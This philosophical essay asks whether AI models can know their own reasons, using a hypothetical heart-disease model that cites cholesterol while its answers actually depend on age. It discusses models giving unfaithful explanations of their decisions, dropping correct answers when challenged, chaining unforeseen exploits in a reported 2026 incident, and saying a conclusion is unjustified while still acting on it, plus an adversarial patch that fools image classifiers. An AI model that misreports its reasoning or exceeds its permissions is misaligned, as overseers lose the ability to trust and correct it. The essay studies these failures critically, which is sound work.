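Testers might check a model's explanations across all medical questions, only those about heart patients, or only those about heart patients over 60 at one clinic. They might find the explanations mostly accurate in the first range, mostly wrong in the second and mostly accurate in the third. A claim that the model "knows its own reasons" is therefore incomplete without a stated range. A developer who tests ten thousand varied questions learns how accurate the explanations are across those questions, but their accuracy may be very different for the questions a particular doctor asks.

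### McDowell's objection

Brandom offered his three-part account as a friendly amendment to the work of the philosopher John McDowell, who rejected it. McDowell objected that Brandom assumed a justification never rules out that the belief is false. Because of that assumption, Brandom's account has to add truth separately, through the attributor's endorsement. For McDowell, seeing that there is a candle is a justification that excludes error, because nobody can see that a candle is there unless it is. The person facing the mirror only seems to see that there is a candle, so she lacks the justification she would have in front of a real one.

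This rests on a demand that a knower's reason be available to her. Gersel, Thybo Jensen and Thaning (2017), in *McDowell's New Conceptualism and the Difference between Chickens, Colours and Cardinals*, explain that for McDowell a reason must be something the thinker can examine for herself and find adequate. A reliable link between her judgements and the facts doesn't make it rational, from her own point of view, to judge one way rather than the other. If somebody tells her about the link, she can use it as a premise to infer the conclusion, but that is different from seeing that the conclusion is true. *The Normative/Agentive Correspondence* raises a related objection to Brandom's method, that it is third-personal throughout and leaves out the first-person perspective.

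By McDowell's standard, the testers' figures can't give the model knowledge of its own reasons, because they give the doctor, not the model, a reason to believe the report. Even a grounded report wouldn't express knowledge unless the fact that age decided the answer were available to the model as its reason for saying so. It's hard to say what that would involve.

Brandom's account is more useful to her if she only wants to decide whether to rely on the report, but McDowell has a point about what she is entitled to call it. If the testers' records contain all the grounds for trusting the explanation, we may be inclined to say that she knows why the model answered as it did and that the model only helped her find out.

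### Sensitivity and safety

Two further tests can separate a report that amounts to knowledge from one that is true by luck. Philosophers devised them for beliefs, but they need little change to apply to reports. Here D stands for "age decided the answer" and R for "the model reports that age decided it".

Sensitivity is Nozick's condition from the discussion of lucky reports. If age had not decided the answer, the model would not have reported that it did:

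¬D □→ ¬R

The box and arrow mean "if the first were so, the second would be so". Safety requires that the report could not easily have been false. In every close case c in which the model reports that age decided the answer, age did decide it:

for every close case c: R(c) → D(c)

To test for sensitivity, we look at the nearest case in which age did not decide the answer, however unusual that case is. To test for safety, we look only at cases that could easily have happened. The driver among the façades fails both tests. If he had been looking at a façade, he would still have thought it was a barn, and he could easily have been looking at one.

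The two heart patients are a poor test of sensitivity. The older man got a "yes" and the younger man a "no", but both answers depended on age, since swapping their ages reverses both results. A model that names age out of habit would therefore be right about both. The testers need a third profile in which the answer depends on something else. Suppose they give the older man very high cholesterol and find that the answer is "yes" whether he is 45 or 65, but "no" if his cholesterol is normal. If the model still explains the "yes" by his age, its original report was probably insensitive. If it names cholesterol instead, it has passed this test, though not necessarily by consulting the cause of its answer. A very high reading stands out in the text, so a person who saw only the text might have named it too.

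To test safety, they would make small changes to the older man's case, such as altering his blood pressure slightly, rephrasing the question or running the model again. If age decides the answer every time, then even a report that names age out of habit is safe, because it stays true in all these similar cases. The same report can therefore be safe and insensitive. But if a slight rise in cholesterol makes cholesterol decide the answer instead, and the model still names age, then its report about the original man was unsafe, even though it was true.

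Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge requires either condition, but the doctor can choose according to what she needs. A safe report is enough if she only wants to avoid a mistake about this man and others very like him. To tell from the explanations which patients the model judged by age and which by something else, she needs the explanations to be sensitive.

Testers can't examine every possible case, but they can count. In an invented example, age drove the model's answer in 30 per cent of cases. The model cites age in 90 per cent of those cases and in 60 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 patients, then, age drove 300 answers, and the model cites age for 270 of them. It also cites age for 420 of the remaining 700. Only 270 of the 690 citations are true, so a citation raises the probability that age was responsible from 30 per cent to about 39 per cent:

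P(D | R) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

If the model had cited age in only 10 per cent of the other cases, there would have been 70 false citations instead of 420. Then 270 out of 340 citations would have been true, or about 79 per cent. The two versions do equally well on patients whose age did drive the answer, so a test of only those patients would show no difference between them. They differ in how often they cite age when it was not responsible, which is roughly how often sensitivity fails.

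The doctor learns more from the first version when it doesn't mention age. Age drove the answer for only 30 of the 310 patients for whom it leaves age out, so the omission lowers the probability that age drove the answer from 30 per cent to about 10.

The choice of range matters too. At a clinic where age drove 80 per cent of the answers, a citation from the first version would be right about 86 per cent of the time, though the model would be no better at reporting its reasons.

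### Whether AI systems know anything

Most of the philosophers and computer scientists who answered a survey in *Defining Knowledge* (2024) agreed that non-human entities can know things, though the question covered animals as well as machines. Some readers will still object that a machine can't know its reasons because it can't know anything.

One reason for the objection is that machines lack conscious experience. *Can AI Know?* (2024) argues that this doesn't matter on the traditional conception of knowledge, which requires a justified true belief that escapes Gettier's problem and doesn't mention experience. Anyone who holds that conception must either accept that an AI system without experience might have knowledge or change the conception to exclude it. If the argument works for knowledge of hearts, it should also work for a model's knowledge of its own reasons, since "age decided the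 answer" describes a computation, not a feeling. The model would still need something that counts as a belief, with a justification that doesn't leave the belief's truth to luck.

Azzouni (2020) is more generous, arguing that the strict conditions philosophers place on knowers hold only in special cases, and that one can attribute knowledge to simple animals and even to devices. Brandom, by contrast, uses the thermometer as his example of something that doesn't know. If devices can know things, perhaps MYCIN, which could display its own rules, knew its reasons in a modest way. But by such a loose standard, calling the model a knower would add little to what the doctor already learns from a record of its accuracy.

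Other philosophers divide knowledge into grades. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) draws on Ernest Sosa, who calls a belief apt when it is true because the believer is competent. Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge and holds that non-human animals can have it. The paper argues that results passed only among machines are animal knowledge at most, and that any higher grade requires someone to have a view of how the results were selected. *Computing Machinery and Knowledge* (2020) requires the higher grade for machine knowledge. An AI agent would have to affirm things aptly, and also reflect on its affirmations and judge them aptly.

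If we apply these grades to self-reports, a report that names age out of habit doesn't reach even the lowest grade, because if it is true, that isn't due to any competence at reporting causes. A grounded report from a model that is generally good at reporting causes might reach it. For the higher grade, the model would also have to judge when its own explanations are reliable, perhaps by recognising that they are accurate for heart patients and poor for skin complaints.

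*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* also discusses a stricter tradition, in which Linda Zagzebski holds that knowledge arises from acts of intellectual virtue and that a virtue includes a desire to be in touch with reality. The paper concludes that when one program proposes results and another checks them, the loop has no such desire, so its results are not knowledge, however reliable. By the same reasoning, a model without that desire would not know its reasons even if it always explained them accurately.

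Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks for knowledge inside the system and finds a kind much like the chicken-sexer's. She starts from Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which falls between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A traditional expert system has explicit knowledge of a rule because programmers have written the rule into it. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs could conform equally well to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, and its behaviour on those pictures won't reveal which, if either, it uses. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when nobody has written the rule down but a single internal structure is responsible for the system's behaviour in all the cases the rule covers.

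Her example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. It might have memorised separately that "Paris" follows each of twelve sentences about the Eiffel Tower. Altering what it stored for one sentence would then leave the other eleven answers unchanged. If one structure instead handles all twelve sentences, altering that structure will change all twelve answers.

Davies himself thought neural networks could not qualify. He required similar inputs to share some property that would engage the common structure, but in a network the pattern of activity for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that language models represent words as points in a numerical space, with similar words close together, and that this closeness may be enough to send them through the same processing.

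Budding's main evidence comes from a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues of an early language model, GPT-J. They edited the model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change largely carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if they had altered a common structure. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Other researchers later found that edits at different places in the network worked about as well, so the method may not have located where the fact is stored. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

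If she is right, a model could have tacit knowledge that heart disease becomes more likely with age, and could use it for every patient. But that wouldn't mean the model knew it had used this knowledge. English speakers follow rules of grammar that most of them can't state, and when asked why a sentence sounds wrong, they may well cite a rule they don't follow. For the model to know its reasons, the structure that produces its diagnoses would also have to affect its explanations. Researchers could check this with the test for grounding, by altering the structure that handles age and seeing whether the explanations change along with the diagnoses.

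Smart, James and colleagues (2020) also object in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* to treating reliability as sufficient, but they accept that it may be enough for knowledge. For example, a novice and an expert birdwatcher may both correctly believe that a bird is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though she can't describe the brain processes that led to it. They argue that people can likewise be justified in believing the output of a machine learning system whose workings nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable on inputs like the present one. Demands for explanation are probably misplaced if their only purpose is to justify believing the output.

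Smart and colleagues object to how people use the output. When a risk score helps to keep someone in prison, they argue, the score's accuracy doesn't morally justify the decision. The prisoner must be able to contest it, for instance by raising circumstances the system didn't consider, and a person must be accountable for it. They therefore want procedures for challenging and reviewing decisions that rely on such systems.

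On this view, a doctor who only wants to know whether her patient has heart disease may not need the model's explanation. A prisoner who wants to contest his score needs to know what decided it, and an accurate self-report could provide that information. But even if the system correctly reported that his postcode had decided his score, he would still need someone with the authority to rule that a postcode is not a valid reason to keep him in prison.

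## Justification as the ability to answer challenges

A prisoner who contests his risk score asks what it is based on and then argues about those grounds, as people do every day with less at stake. If someone insists on a surprising claim, gives reasons that plainly don't support it, and has no reply when a listener points this out, we expect him to find better reasons or drop the claim. Some philosophers conclude that justification is dialectical, meaning that being justified in a belief consists in being able to defend it against appropriate challenges. Brandom disagrees, so he can credit his pottery expert with knowledge she can't defend.

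Language models can usually argue with a doctor about heart disease for as long as the doctor likes, but whether they do well by this standard depends on what a speaker commits to by giving a reason.

### Giving a reason as taking a stand

Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, opposes what he calls the Spectatorial Conception. On this view, facts that were in place before anyone asked determine whether a belief is justified, and a person who gives her reasons is reporting those facts as best she can. William Alston's theory is an example. For Alston, a belief is justified if it rests on an adequate ground, whether or not the person ever defends it aloud. The ground is whatever psychological state fed into the process that produced the belief.

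Theories of this sort need to explain what makes a belief rest on one ground rather than another, because someone can have excellent evidence and still believe out of wishful thinking. Gilbert Harman answers that a person's reasons are the considerations that explain why she believes as she does. He thinks much of this reasoning is unconscious, so he doubts that people can often say what their reasons are. A researcher who calls a model's explanation unfaithful similarly treats explanations as descriptions of something that has already happened.

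Leite starts by observing that a person asked why she believes something usually thinks about the subject, not her own psychology. A friend who asks whether she is really willing to base her belief in a suspect's innocence on a convicted felon's word is asking her to decide. If she answered that, to the best of her knowledge, the felon's word was her reason, the friend would tell her to make up her mind.

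These habits might be misguided, so Leite adds an argument about criticism. Suppose someone gives a reason for her belief and a critic shows that it fails. If she had only offered a hypothesis about what caused her belief, she could answer that the hypothesis may be wrong, that the belief may rest on something better, and that she needn't change anything. We wouldn't accept this answer, because by giving the reason she took on an obligation to drop the belief or find better support if the reason failed.

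Last, Leite considers someone who discovers what her belief rests on and thinks it is a poor reason. On the Spectatorial Conception, she should be able to say that her belief rests on the felon's word but that she doesn't base it on his word, because he is unreliable. Leite finds this incoherent. He thinks the conception separates the causes of the belief from the person who must answer for it, so judging her by those causes would be like judging her by her heart rate. Causal control over her beliefs wouldn't restore the connection, since a skilled hypnotist controls what his victims believe and their beliefs still aren't his.

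Leite concludes that sincerely giving a reason can settle what one's reason is, much as sincerely declaring an intention can settle what one intends. On his account, a consideration is someone's reason if she believes it, endorses it as adequate support, and is committed to responding suitably if it proves inadequate. These commitments must also help explain what she thinks and does. A rationaliser fails this last requirement. He sincerely offers reasons and even uses them in private thought, but they aren't his reasons because they don't explain why he believes as he does.

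People can have reasons they have never stated. Someone crossing a snowy meadow sees footprints and remarks that somebody has been there recently. The footprints are her reason because she would cite them if a companion asked, and would reconsider her remark if the marks turned out not to be footprints.

On this view, a person is justified in a belief if they could defend it with reasons that really support it, given enough time and a clear head. An inarticulate mechanic can do this by tapping on the right part and telling the customer to listen. Persuading the audience isn't enough, since a speaker may be "silver-tongued but benighted", a description that also fits a model that argues well for a wrong diagnosis.

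Giving a reason also commits the speaker to its being a good one. In an example from Leite's *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, a man says that his lawn has moles and cites the holes and collapsed tunnels. When a visitor asks whether holes are a good sign of moles, he replies that he has no idea. He has therefore not defended his claim at all. Models seldom fail in this way. They can explain at length why high cholesterol counts towards a diagnosis of heart disease, but it is harder to tell whether they will rely on cholesterol when they diagnose the next patient.

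### Where the burden of proof lies

Robert Audi objects that a person can have a justified belief without being able to show that it is justified, just as a small child can have a good character without being able to defend it against attack. Alston thinks that anyone who denies this has confused the state of being justified with the activity of justifying. Leite answers that his view doesn't count the beliefs of young children and dogs as unjustified, because the standard doesn't apply to those who can't evaluate reasons or take on commitments. He adds that people may rely on a dog as they rely on an instrument, but a dog can't invite anyone to take its word.

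This reply doesn't help with adults like the pottery expert, who can evaluate reasons in general but has none to offer for her first impression of a fragment. Leite would presumably have to say that she isn't justified until she learns of her record. That may not be a serious problem for his view, since she distrusts the impression herself.

A more general worry is that defending a belief requires other beliefs, which need defending in turn. The default-and-challenge model, which David Annis and Michael Williams developed in different versions, addresses this by dividing the burden of proof. A claim stands until someone raises a doubt that itself has grounds. If someone claims to have seen a colleague at the station, repeatedly asking "how do you know?" doesn't unsettle the claim, but evidence that the colleague was abroad that day does, and the speaker must then answer it or withdraw the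 claim. Williams therefore disagrees with Leite and holds that being justified in a belief can't always require being able to justify it.

Leite keeps the requirement but allows the exchange of reasons to end. Perrine examines how it is supposed to end in *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism*. A woman tells her husband that her sister is unhappy at work. He asks why she thinks so, and she says that her mother just told her on the phone. It would be ridiculous for him to then ask why she thinks it was her mother. Leite explains this by saying that a speaker owes no further reasons for a claim once she correctly and responsibly believes there is no reason to doubt it.

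Perrine objects that this would end conversations too early. Someone who has carefully studied his state's tax law tells a friend that houses built between 1962 and 1975 don't qualify for a tax break. He is right, and there is no reason to doubt him, but if the friend is filling in a tax return, she may still ask for his reasons. So Leite has not said when a persistent questioner goes too far.

A defender of the default-and-challenge model could reply that the friend is asking for information, not raising a doubt. On this view, the claim is justified whether or not he gets an answer, but he has money at stake and wants to see the grounds for himself. That seems right about tax law. The reply is a weaker defense of an AI system's account of its own reasons, because the way developers train these systems already gives us a reason to doubt that account.

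Perrine also argues that Leite's view leads to a vicious regress. In Perrine's example, Selina has three beliefs, each of which is a good reason for the other two. She bases the first on the second and the second on the third. She must also be able to defend the third, but anything she could cite would make her reasoning circular. Leite can reply that Selina might have been justified without building this chain, and that being able to defend each belief doesn't mean being able to defend them all at once. Perrine accepts that someone who hasn't built the chain escapes the regress, but points out that people do build such chains. Even if Selina is entitled to stop after the second belief, she isn't required to.

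Leite could also reply that Selina can defend her third belief by saying that there is no reason to doubt it, defend that claim in the same way, and so on indefinitely. Williams's approach, which lets some claims stand without a defence, is simpler. Either way, a doctor questioning a model will stop after three or four questions.

### The two patients again

Suppose both men now have the same high cholesterol reading, so that their profiles still differ only in age. The doctor enters the older man's profile, and the model answers that he has heart disease. She asks why, and it says that his cholesterol is high. She objects that many people with such a reading have healthy hearts. The model agrees, but says that the reading counts for more in a man who also has chest pain and a flat ST segment. She asks whether the laboratory could have made a mistake. The model says that it could have, and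 that a normal result on a second test would make the model less confident. Finally, she asks whether the man's age made any difference. The model says no, it would have given the same answer for a younger man with these results.

She enters the younger man's profile, and the model answers that he doesn't have heart disease. She repeats the comparison several times and gets the same pair of answers.

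The model defended cholesterol well as a reason for its diagnosis. It answered two fair objections and even described what would change its conclusion. Cholesterol may also have contributed to the diagnosis, which the doctor could check by lowering the older man's reading and seeing whether the diagnosis changed. But the model's claim that age didn't matter failed, because it treated a younger man with the same results differently. The doctor could have kept questioning the model about the older man without discovering this.

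When she points out the discrepancy, the model could take its commitment seriously by admitting that age mattered after all, or by standing by what it said and changing the younger man's diagnosis. It would not be taking the commitment seriously if it replied that the younger man's cholesterol was less worrying, even though the two readings are identical, or if it admitted the mistake and then denied using age in the next patient's diagnosis.

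A model might base its first answer on age, cite cholesterol when explaining it, and then judge every later patient by cholesterol. Its explanation of the first answer would still be false. On Leite's view, though, cholesterol could have become its reason from then on, as it could for a person who reconsiders when a colleague questions her. The doctor would be misled about the first diagnosis but would know what to expect from the next. This could happen within a single conversation, because the explanation becomes part of the text from which the model computes its later answers. How often explanations match later behavior is an empirical question.

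### Whether age was the model's reason

Keeling (2022), in *Believing for a Reason is (at Least) Nearly Self-Intimating*, gives some grounds for thinking that age was not one of the model's reasons at all. If so, it would be a mistake to call age its real reason and cholesterol its excuse. She argues that an adult who believes something for a reason is in a position to form a true and justified belief that this is her reason. Reasons make our beliefs intelligible to us, which they couldn't do if we had no way of telling what they were.

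Keeling borrows the case of Norman from Laurence BonJour. Norman has a reliable sixth sense that he knows nothing about, and he finds himself believing that the president is in New York without any idea why. Keeling adds Clara, who reads in the newspaper that the president is in town but doesn't form the belief. That afternoon she develops a sixth sense too, and it makes her believe it. She can point to the newspaper as a good reason for her belief, but it isn't why she has the belief, and she is as baffled as Norman about the real source. Keeling holds that neither of them believes for a reason. In her view, a factor is merely a cause of someone's belief if that person can't learn that it influenced her.

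By this test, if the model had no way of learning that age changed its answer, age was only a cause of the answer, not a reason for it. Cholesterol can't explain why the model treated the two men differently either, so it may have had no reason for doing so.

Keeling restricts her claim to subjects with the capacities of most adult humans, such as the ability to reflect critically on their own beliefs. Her cat can perhaps believe things for reasons without being able to state them. Models produce fluent text about reasons, but whether they have these capacities is part of the dispute. She also claims only that someone who has a reason can state it, and she accepts that people sometimes state reasons they didn't have.

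Her account of how people learn their reasons raises a problem for models' explanations of their answers. To find out why they believe it will rain, people consider the reasons to expect rain, think of the grey clouds, and name them. This works if their beliefs depend on the reasons they think are good. A model that did the same would consider the reasons to expect heart disease and name cholesterol, whatever had determined its answer. It would be right only if its answers already depended on the reasons it endorses.

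### What keeping a commitment would take

Leite holds that a person's later behavior shows her commitments. If she is committed to a reason for a belief, she cites it when the question comes up again, acknowledges it when reminded, and gives up or hedges the belief if the reason fails. He allows that conditions such as amnesia and exhaustion can hide a commitment she still has.

A model usually begins a new conversation without the text of the old one, and cannot recover it unless the software has saved it. But a commitment could still persist through the model's parameters. If they dispose it both to cite cholesterol for patients of this kind and to judge them by cholesterol, it will do both in every conversation about such patients, even though the conversations are unconnected. The doctor could check for this by asking about similar patients in ten separate conversations.

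A model should also keep a commitment when someone challenges it without giving a reason. If the doctor says only that she is surprised and would have thought it was his blood pressure, she hasn't given the model a reason to retract anything. Experiments on questions of fact suggest that models often retract anyway. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, cites studies by Laban and colleagues (2023) and Sharma and colleagues (2024) in which models abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them. Models can also abandon correct answers when no user challenges them. When Huang and colleagues (2024) had models review their own answers with no outside feedback, the models changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse.

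Kumaran and colleagues (2025), whom Agolli also cites, found that Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, yielded readily to contrary advice when its confidence was below a certain threshold and abruptly became resistant above it. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Yielding more easily when less sure is reasonable, but they also found that models gave contrary advice more weight than a calculation from the evidence would warrant, and that models became more confident in an answer when shown that they had given it before.

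Newer models have since replaced most of those in these studies, and a model may hold to an account of its own reasons more or less firmly than to a fact. Still, the studies suggest how to test for commitment. A model that always apologises would do perfectly on a test made up of good objections, and a model that never apologises would do perfectly on a test made up of empty ones. The testers need both kinds, and need to see whether the model withdraws its claim about age when the doctor produces the two profiles but keeps it when she only sounds doubtful. (They also need to agree with the model about which doubts have grounds, which can't be taken for granted.)

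Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that only people can answer for a commitment that fails. In a conversation between a person and a language model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what follows, and the output has no standing until a person takes it up. The model supplies sentences that people can treat as moves in an argument, but it undertakes no commitments. Fenoglio considers the evidence that models can report on their own states, but holds that even reliable reports would not give them commitments. On this view, having a commitment means having a position in a practice whose members can challenge and sanction one another, and no test of behaviour could establish that. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

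On this account, people remain responsible even when they lose track of what a system is doing. Fenoglio discusses an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026, in which models pursuing a narrow test objective chained together exploits that nobody had foreseen. People had set the objective and the permissions, so they had to answer for the result.

If Fenoglio is right, the model that denied using age broke no commitment, because it had none. But the doctor still needs to distinguish a model that keeps to its stated reasons from one that doesn't, and Fenoglio's scheme gives both the same standing. Tests of how the models behave can tell them apart. A hospital that has run those tests could vouch for the explanations, as it does for its opening hours, and the commitment would then be the hospital's.

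### When stated judgement and conduct diverge

A model might also concede an objection without changing what it does. Suppose the doctor persuades it that its diagnosis of the older man isn't justified, and it says so, but it goes on planning his treatment as if he had the disease. Philosophers use the term "epistemic akrasia" for believing something while judging that the belief isn't justified. On Leite's view this looks like a plain failure to honour a commitment, but Agolli argues that in an AI agent it could be a sign of competence.

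In Agolli's example, an agent reasons correctly that a program has a security flaw. A checker with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, though it can't point to an error. This time the warning is mistaken. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but keeps it. Designers might want to prevent this by requiring the agent to drop any conclusion it judges unjustified.

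Agolli uses invented figures to show how such a rule could do harm. In 1,000 cases where the checker has issued a warning, 900 conclusions come from bad reasoning and 100 from good reasoning. An internal signal that the agent's self-assessment can't access is present in 95 of the good cases and 45 of the bad ones. The agent gains a point for each good conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each bad one. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 140 and scores 50. It would score 0 by dropping every conclusion and minus 800 by keeping them all.

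The self-assessment relies on other information and is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. It rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, but 57 of those 101 are good, so following it would lower the score from 50 to 37. An assessment can therefore be right more than nine times in ten and still be wrong in most of the cases where it rejects a conclusion the agent keeps. Its rejections are useful as a reason to check, since 44 of the 101 rejected conclusions are bad, compared with 1 of the 39 it approves.

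This is a hard case for dialectical justification. The warning has good grounds, because the checker is usually right, and the agent can't answer it, because the part that would have to reply has no access to the signal. Yet the agent does better by continuing to use the conclusion. People who rely on its conclusions may welcome this, but anyone who took its statement "this isn't justified" to mean that it had stopped using the conclusion would be misled.

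Agolli doesn't claim that any existing system works like this. Researchers have found internal signals that indicate whether a model's answer is correct, but none have measured a signal for whether its reasoning was sound. Wang and colleagues (2026), whom Agolli cites, found a simpler mismatch between what models say and what they do. The confidence models expressed in words didn't guide their decisions about whether to answer, even when the penalties for error made it best to abstain.

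It may also be too generous to attribute belief and judgement to a model that could simply have produced two sentences in response to two prompts. Agolli would require that the agent use its conclusion as a premise in further work, and that its adverse judgement affect how it reports the conclusion and whether it asks for a check. The model that denied using age was not akratic in this sense, because it described its own conduct wrongly but never judged that it ought not to use age.

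Even so, one of Agolli's arguments applies to it, namely that a conflict between two attitudes doesn't show which of them should change. Older men have more heart disease, so the model may well be right to use age, and if so, its denial should be corrected. If it had denied using the patient's postcode while relying on it, the reliance would probably be at fault. If a developer only rewards agreement between explanations and answers, either could change, and the model may learn to admit judging patients by postcode instead of learning to stop.

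## The assumption of a shared context and where learned reasoning breaks it

The shared-context assumption is that speaker and hearer agree on what words mean, what needs no defence and which doubts are worth raising. When one doctor tells another that he went by the ST segment on a patient's ECG, she assumes that they mean the same thing by the term, that he can read the trace, and that if he is wrong, it will be in one of a few familiar ways. The assumption is mostly true between people with similar training, so they seldom notice making it. It may not hold when a language model explains its reasons. The model learned its vocabulary from people, but its developers trained it to give good answers, and it can do that without reaching them as people would.

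### What speakers take for granted

Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, describes a speaker as presupposing whatever she treats as background information that her hearers share. In the simplest version of his account, this background is common belief. A group commonly believes φ if everyone in it believes φ, everyone believes that everyone believes φ, and so on. If Eφ means that everyone in the group believes φ, then:

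Cφ ⟺ Eφ ∧ EEφ ∧ EEEφ ∧ …

A speaker presupposes what she believes to be common belief. Two people in the same conversation can therefore presuppose different things. When they do, at least one of them has a false belief, and they may not notice.

Hearers also accept presuppositions without discussing them. In Stalnaker's example, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may not have known that she has a sister, but Alice is plainly presupposing it, and he will normally go along with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* adds that once hearers accept an assertion, its content joins the common ground and the speakers presuppose it from then on. So if a model tells the doctor that "it was mainly the ST segment" and she accepts this, she also accepts that there was one main factor and that it was what cardiologists call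 the ST segment. When she later asks whether a second trace would help, she is already assuming both points.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could have common knowledge if it requires an endless series of levels. In *Common knowledge and its limits*, Nagel (2024) recounts Harvey Lederman's argument that people judge things slightly imprecisely, and each must allow for the other's imprecision as well as her own. These allowances grow with every level until the group commonly knows nothing of substance. Nagel prefers to treat common knowledge as a single state that people enter together, in which the speaker offers something and the addressee decides whether the pair accepts it. On this account, the doctor doesn't need an endless series of levels, but she must evaluate what the model offers. To do that, she needs some idea of what might be wrong with it.

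### Which errors a knower must have ruled out

How much a speaker must have ruled out seems to depend on the conversation. *Assertion, Knowledge, and Invariant Standards* discusses a commonly used pair of cases in which someone believes that her bank is open on Saturday mornings. Almost everyone would say that she knows it is open if little depends on it, but that she doesn't if a mistake would be disastrous, even though her evidence is the same.

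Contextualists explain this by saying that the word "knows" expresses different standards in different conversations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism*, their thesis is about sentences that attribute knowledge, not about knowledge itself. Keith DeRose used the thesis against scepticism, arguing that a sceptic can set a standard nobody meets without showing that people fail to meet the more relaxed standards of ordinary talk.

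*Elusive knowledge* (Lewis, 1996) gives the best-known version. A person knows that P if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is false, except those that the people discussing her are properly ignoring. Most of the paper is about when it is proper to ignore a possibility. Nobody may ignore what is actually the case. People may ignore less when an error would be disastrous, though even a jury may ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot. If one possibility can't be ignored, neither can another that closely resembles it, which is how Lewis deals with the fake barns. Once somebody draws attention to a possibility, the people in that conversation are no longer ignoring it at all.

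Lewis's other rules are permissions. People may assume that perception, memory and testimony are working properly unless something suggests otherwise. They may also ignore what those around them normally ignore, if everyone expects everyone else to do so.

This last permission is the one that causes trouble with machines. The doctors in a hospital all ignore the possibility that a colleague made a diagnosis from the typeface of the laboratory report, and each expects the others to ignore it. They are entitled to ignore it because no doctor diagnoses that way. Out of a habit formed with people, they will probably ignore the same possibility when they discuss a model's diagnosis. But if the model does respond to the typeface, then by Lewis's first rule they were never entitled to ignore it.

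Many philosophers reject contextualism and think the standard for knowing stays fixed. Even if they are right, the doctor must still decide which possible errors to check before she relies on the model.

### Why trust and challenge both depend on it

Someone who trusts by default still has to recognise reasons for doubt. A doctor can do this with a colleague who has been awake for twenty hours, or who saw three heart attacks this morning and is now too quick to diagnose them. A model doesn't get tired, and its tone may be the same whether it is right or wrong. The doctor may notice nothing suspicious because she doesn't know what to look for.

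The default-and-challenge model of justification has the same weakness, because the hearer has to raise a doubt that has grounds. J. L. Austin held that a doubt about whether someone is deceiving us should be of an "intelligible kind", one that people can look into because something suggests a motive. David Annis pointed out that the appropriate questions also vary with the occasion. An ordinary person can support the claim that a virus causes polio by saying he remembers reading that Salk said so, but the same answer from a candidate in a medical examination would show that she knew too little. The examiner can ask for more because he knows what a doctor should have learned and where students usually go wrong. A hearer who doesn't know how a speaker could go wrong doesn't know what to ask, so finding no problem with a claim may only show that she didn't think of the right questions.

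### Epistemic opacity

Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition of not being able to see how a process works. A process p is epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if X does not then know every element of p that matters to assessing its results:

Opaque(p, X, t) ⟺ there is an epistemically relevant element e of p such that X does not know e at t

Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023), in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, object that this leaves "know" undefined. They propose that an algorithm is opaque to someone who lacks a justification for its input, its procedure or its output. In their example, a user gives a photograph of a cat to a program that detects dogs, without realising that the program checks the shape of the head. The user can see the whole photograph but lacks a justification for the input, because she doesn't know which of the photograph's properties count.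 Similarly, the doctor can type in every line of a patient's profile without knowing which details count.

A person can overcome ordinary opacity by learning what she doesn't know. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all its relevant elements. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, applies this to many AI systems now used in science, which she says are black boxes even to their developers. A developer can look up any single multiplication in a language model, but there are far too many for anyone to trace how a patient's profile leads to a "yes".

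Doctors can't see inside their colleagues' brains either, but they still understand one another because they can guess fairly well what a mind like their own is thinking. Opacity becomes a problem for the shared-context assumption when it hides a difference the hearer would not have guessed.

### A feature nobody has named

In 2018, researchers at Google reported that a neural network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of their retina. Eye specialists did not know how to do this, so they had no word for whatever the network was using.

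That network only gave answers, but a language model can also be asked for its reasons. Suppose a language model reads heart traces as well as the rest of the profile, and training has made it sensitive to a faint pattern in the timing of successive beats that no cardiologist has described. The pattern predicts heart disease, and 90% of patients who show it also have a flat ST segment. When the doctor asks for the model's reason, it must answer in words it learned from people, and the closest phrase is "a flat ST segment". It could instead say that it noticed something in the timing that it can't name, but people rarely wrote that way about heart traces, and the raters who helped tune the model probably preferred the familiar phrase.

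For the 90 patients, the explanation describes the trace correctly and is wrong only about what decided the answer, so the doctor will notice no error. For the other 10, the model outputs "yes" with an explanation that cites a flat ST segment that isn't there. The doctor will naturally conclude that the model misread the trace, and may overrule a correct diagnosis.

She could expose the false explanation by altering only the ST segment. Finding the true one is harder, because she would have to vary the timing of the beats and has no reason to try that before any of the trace's countless other properties. Asking the model again won't help much either, because if she asks about the ST segment, it will keep answering about the ST segment.

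### Mistakes no colleague would make

Koskinen describes a small round patch, designed by Brown and colleagues (2018), that anyone can print, place in a scene and photograph. To a person it looks like a psychedelic jumble of colours, but image classifiers (programs that name what is in a picture) label the whole scene a toaster. The designers attribute this to training in which each picture had only one correct label. The classifiers therefore learned to detect the most prominent item, they argue, and the patch is more prominent to them than any real object. Koskinen notes that it is still not entirely clear why the patch works.

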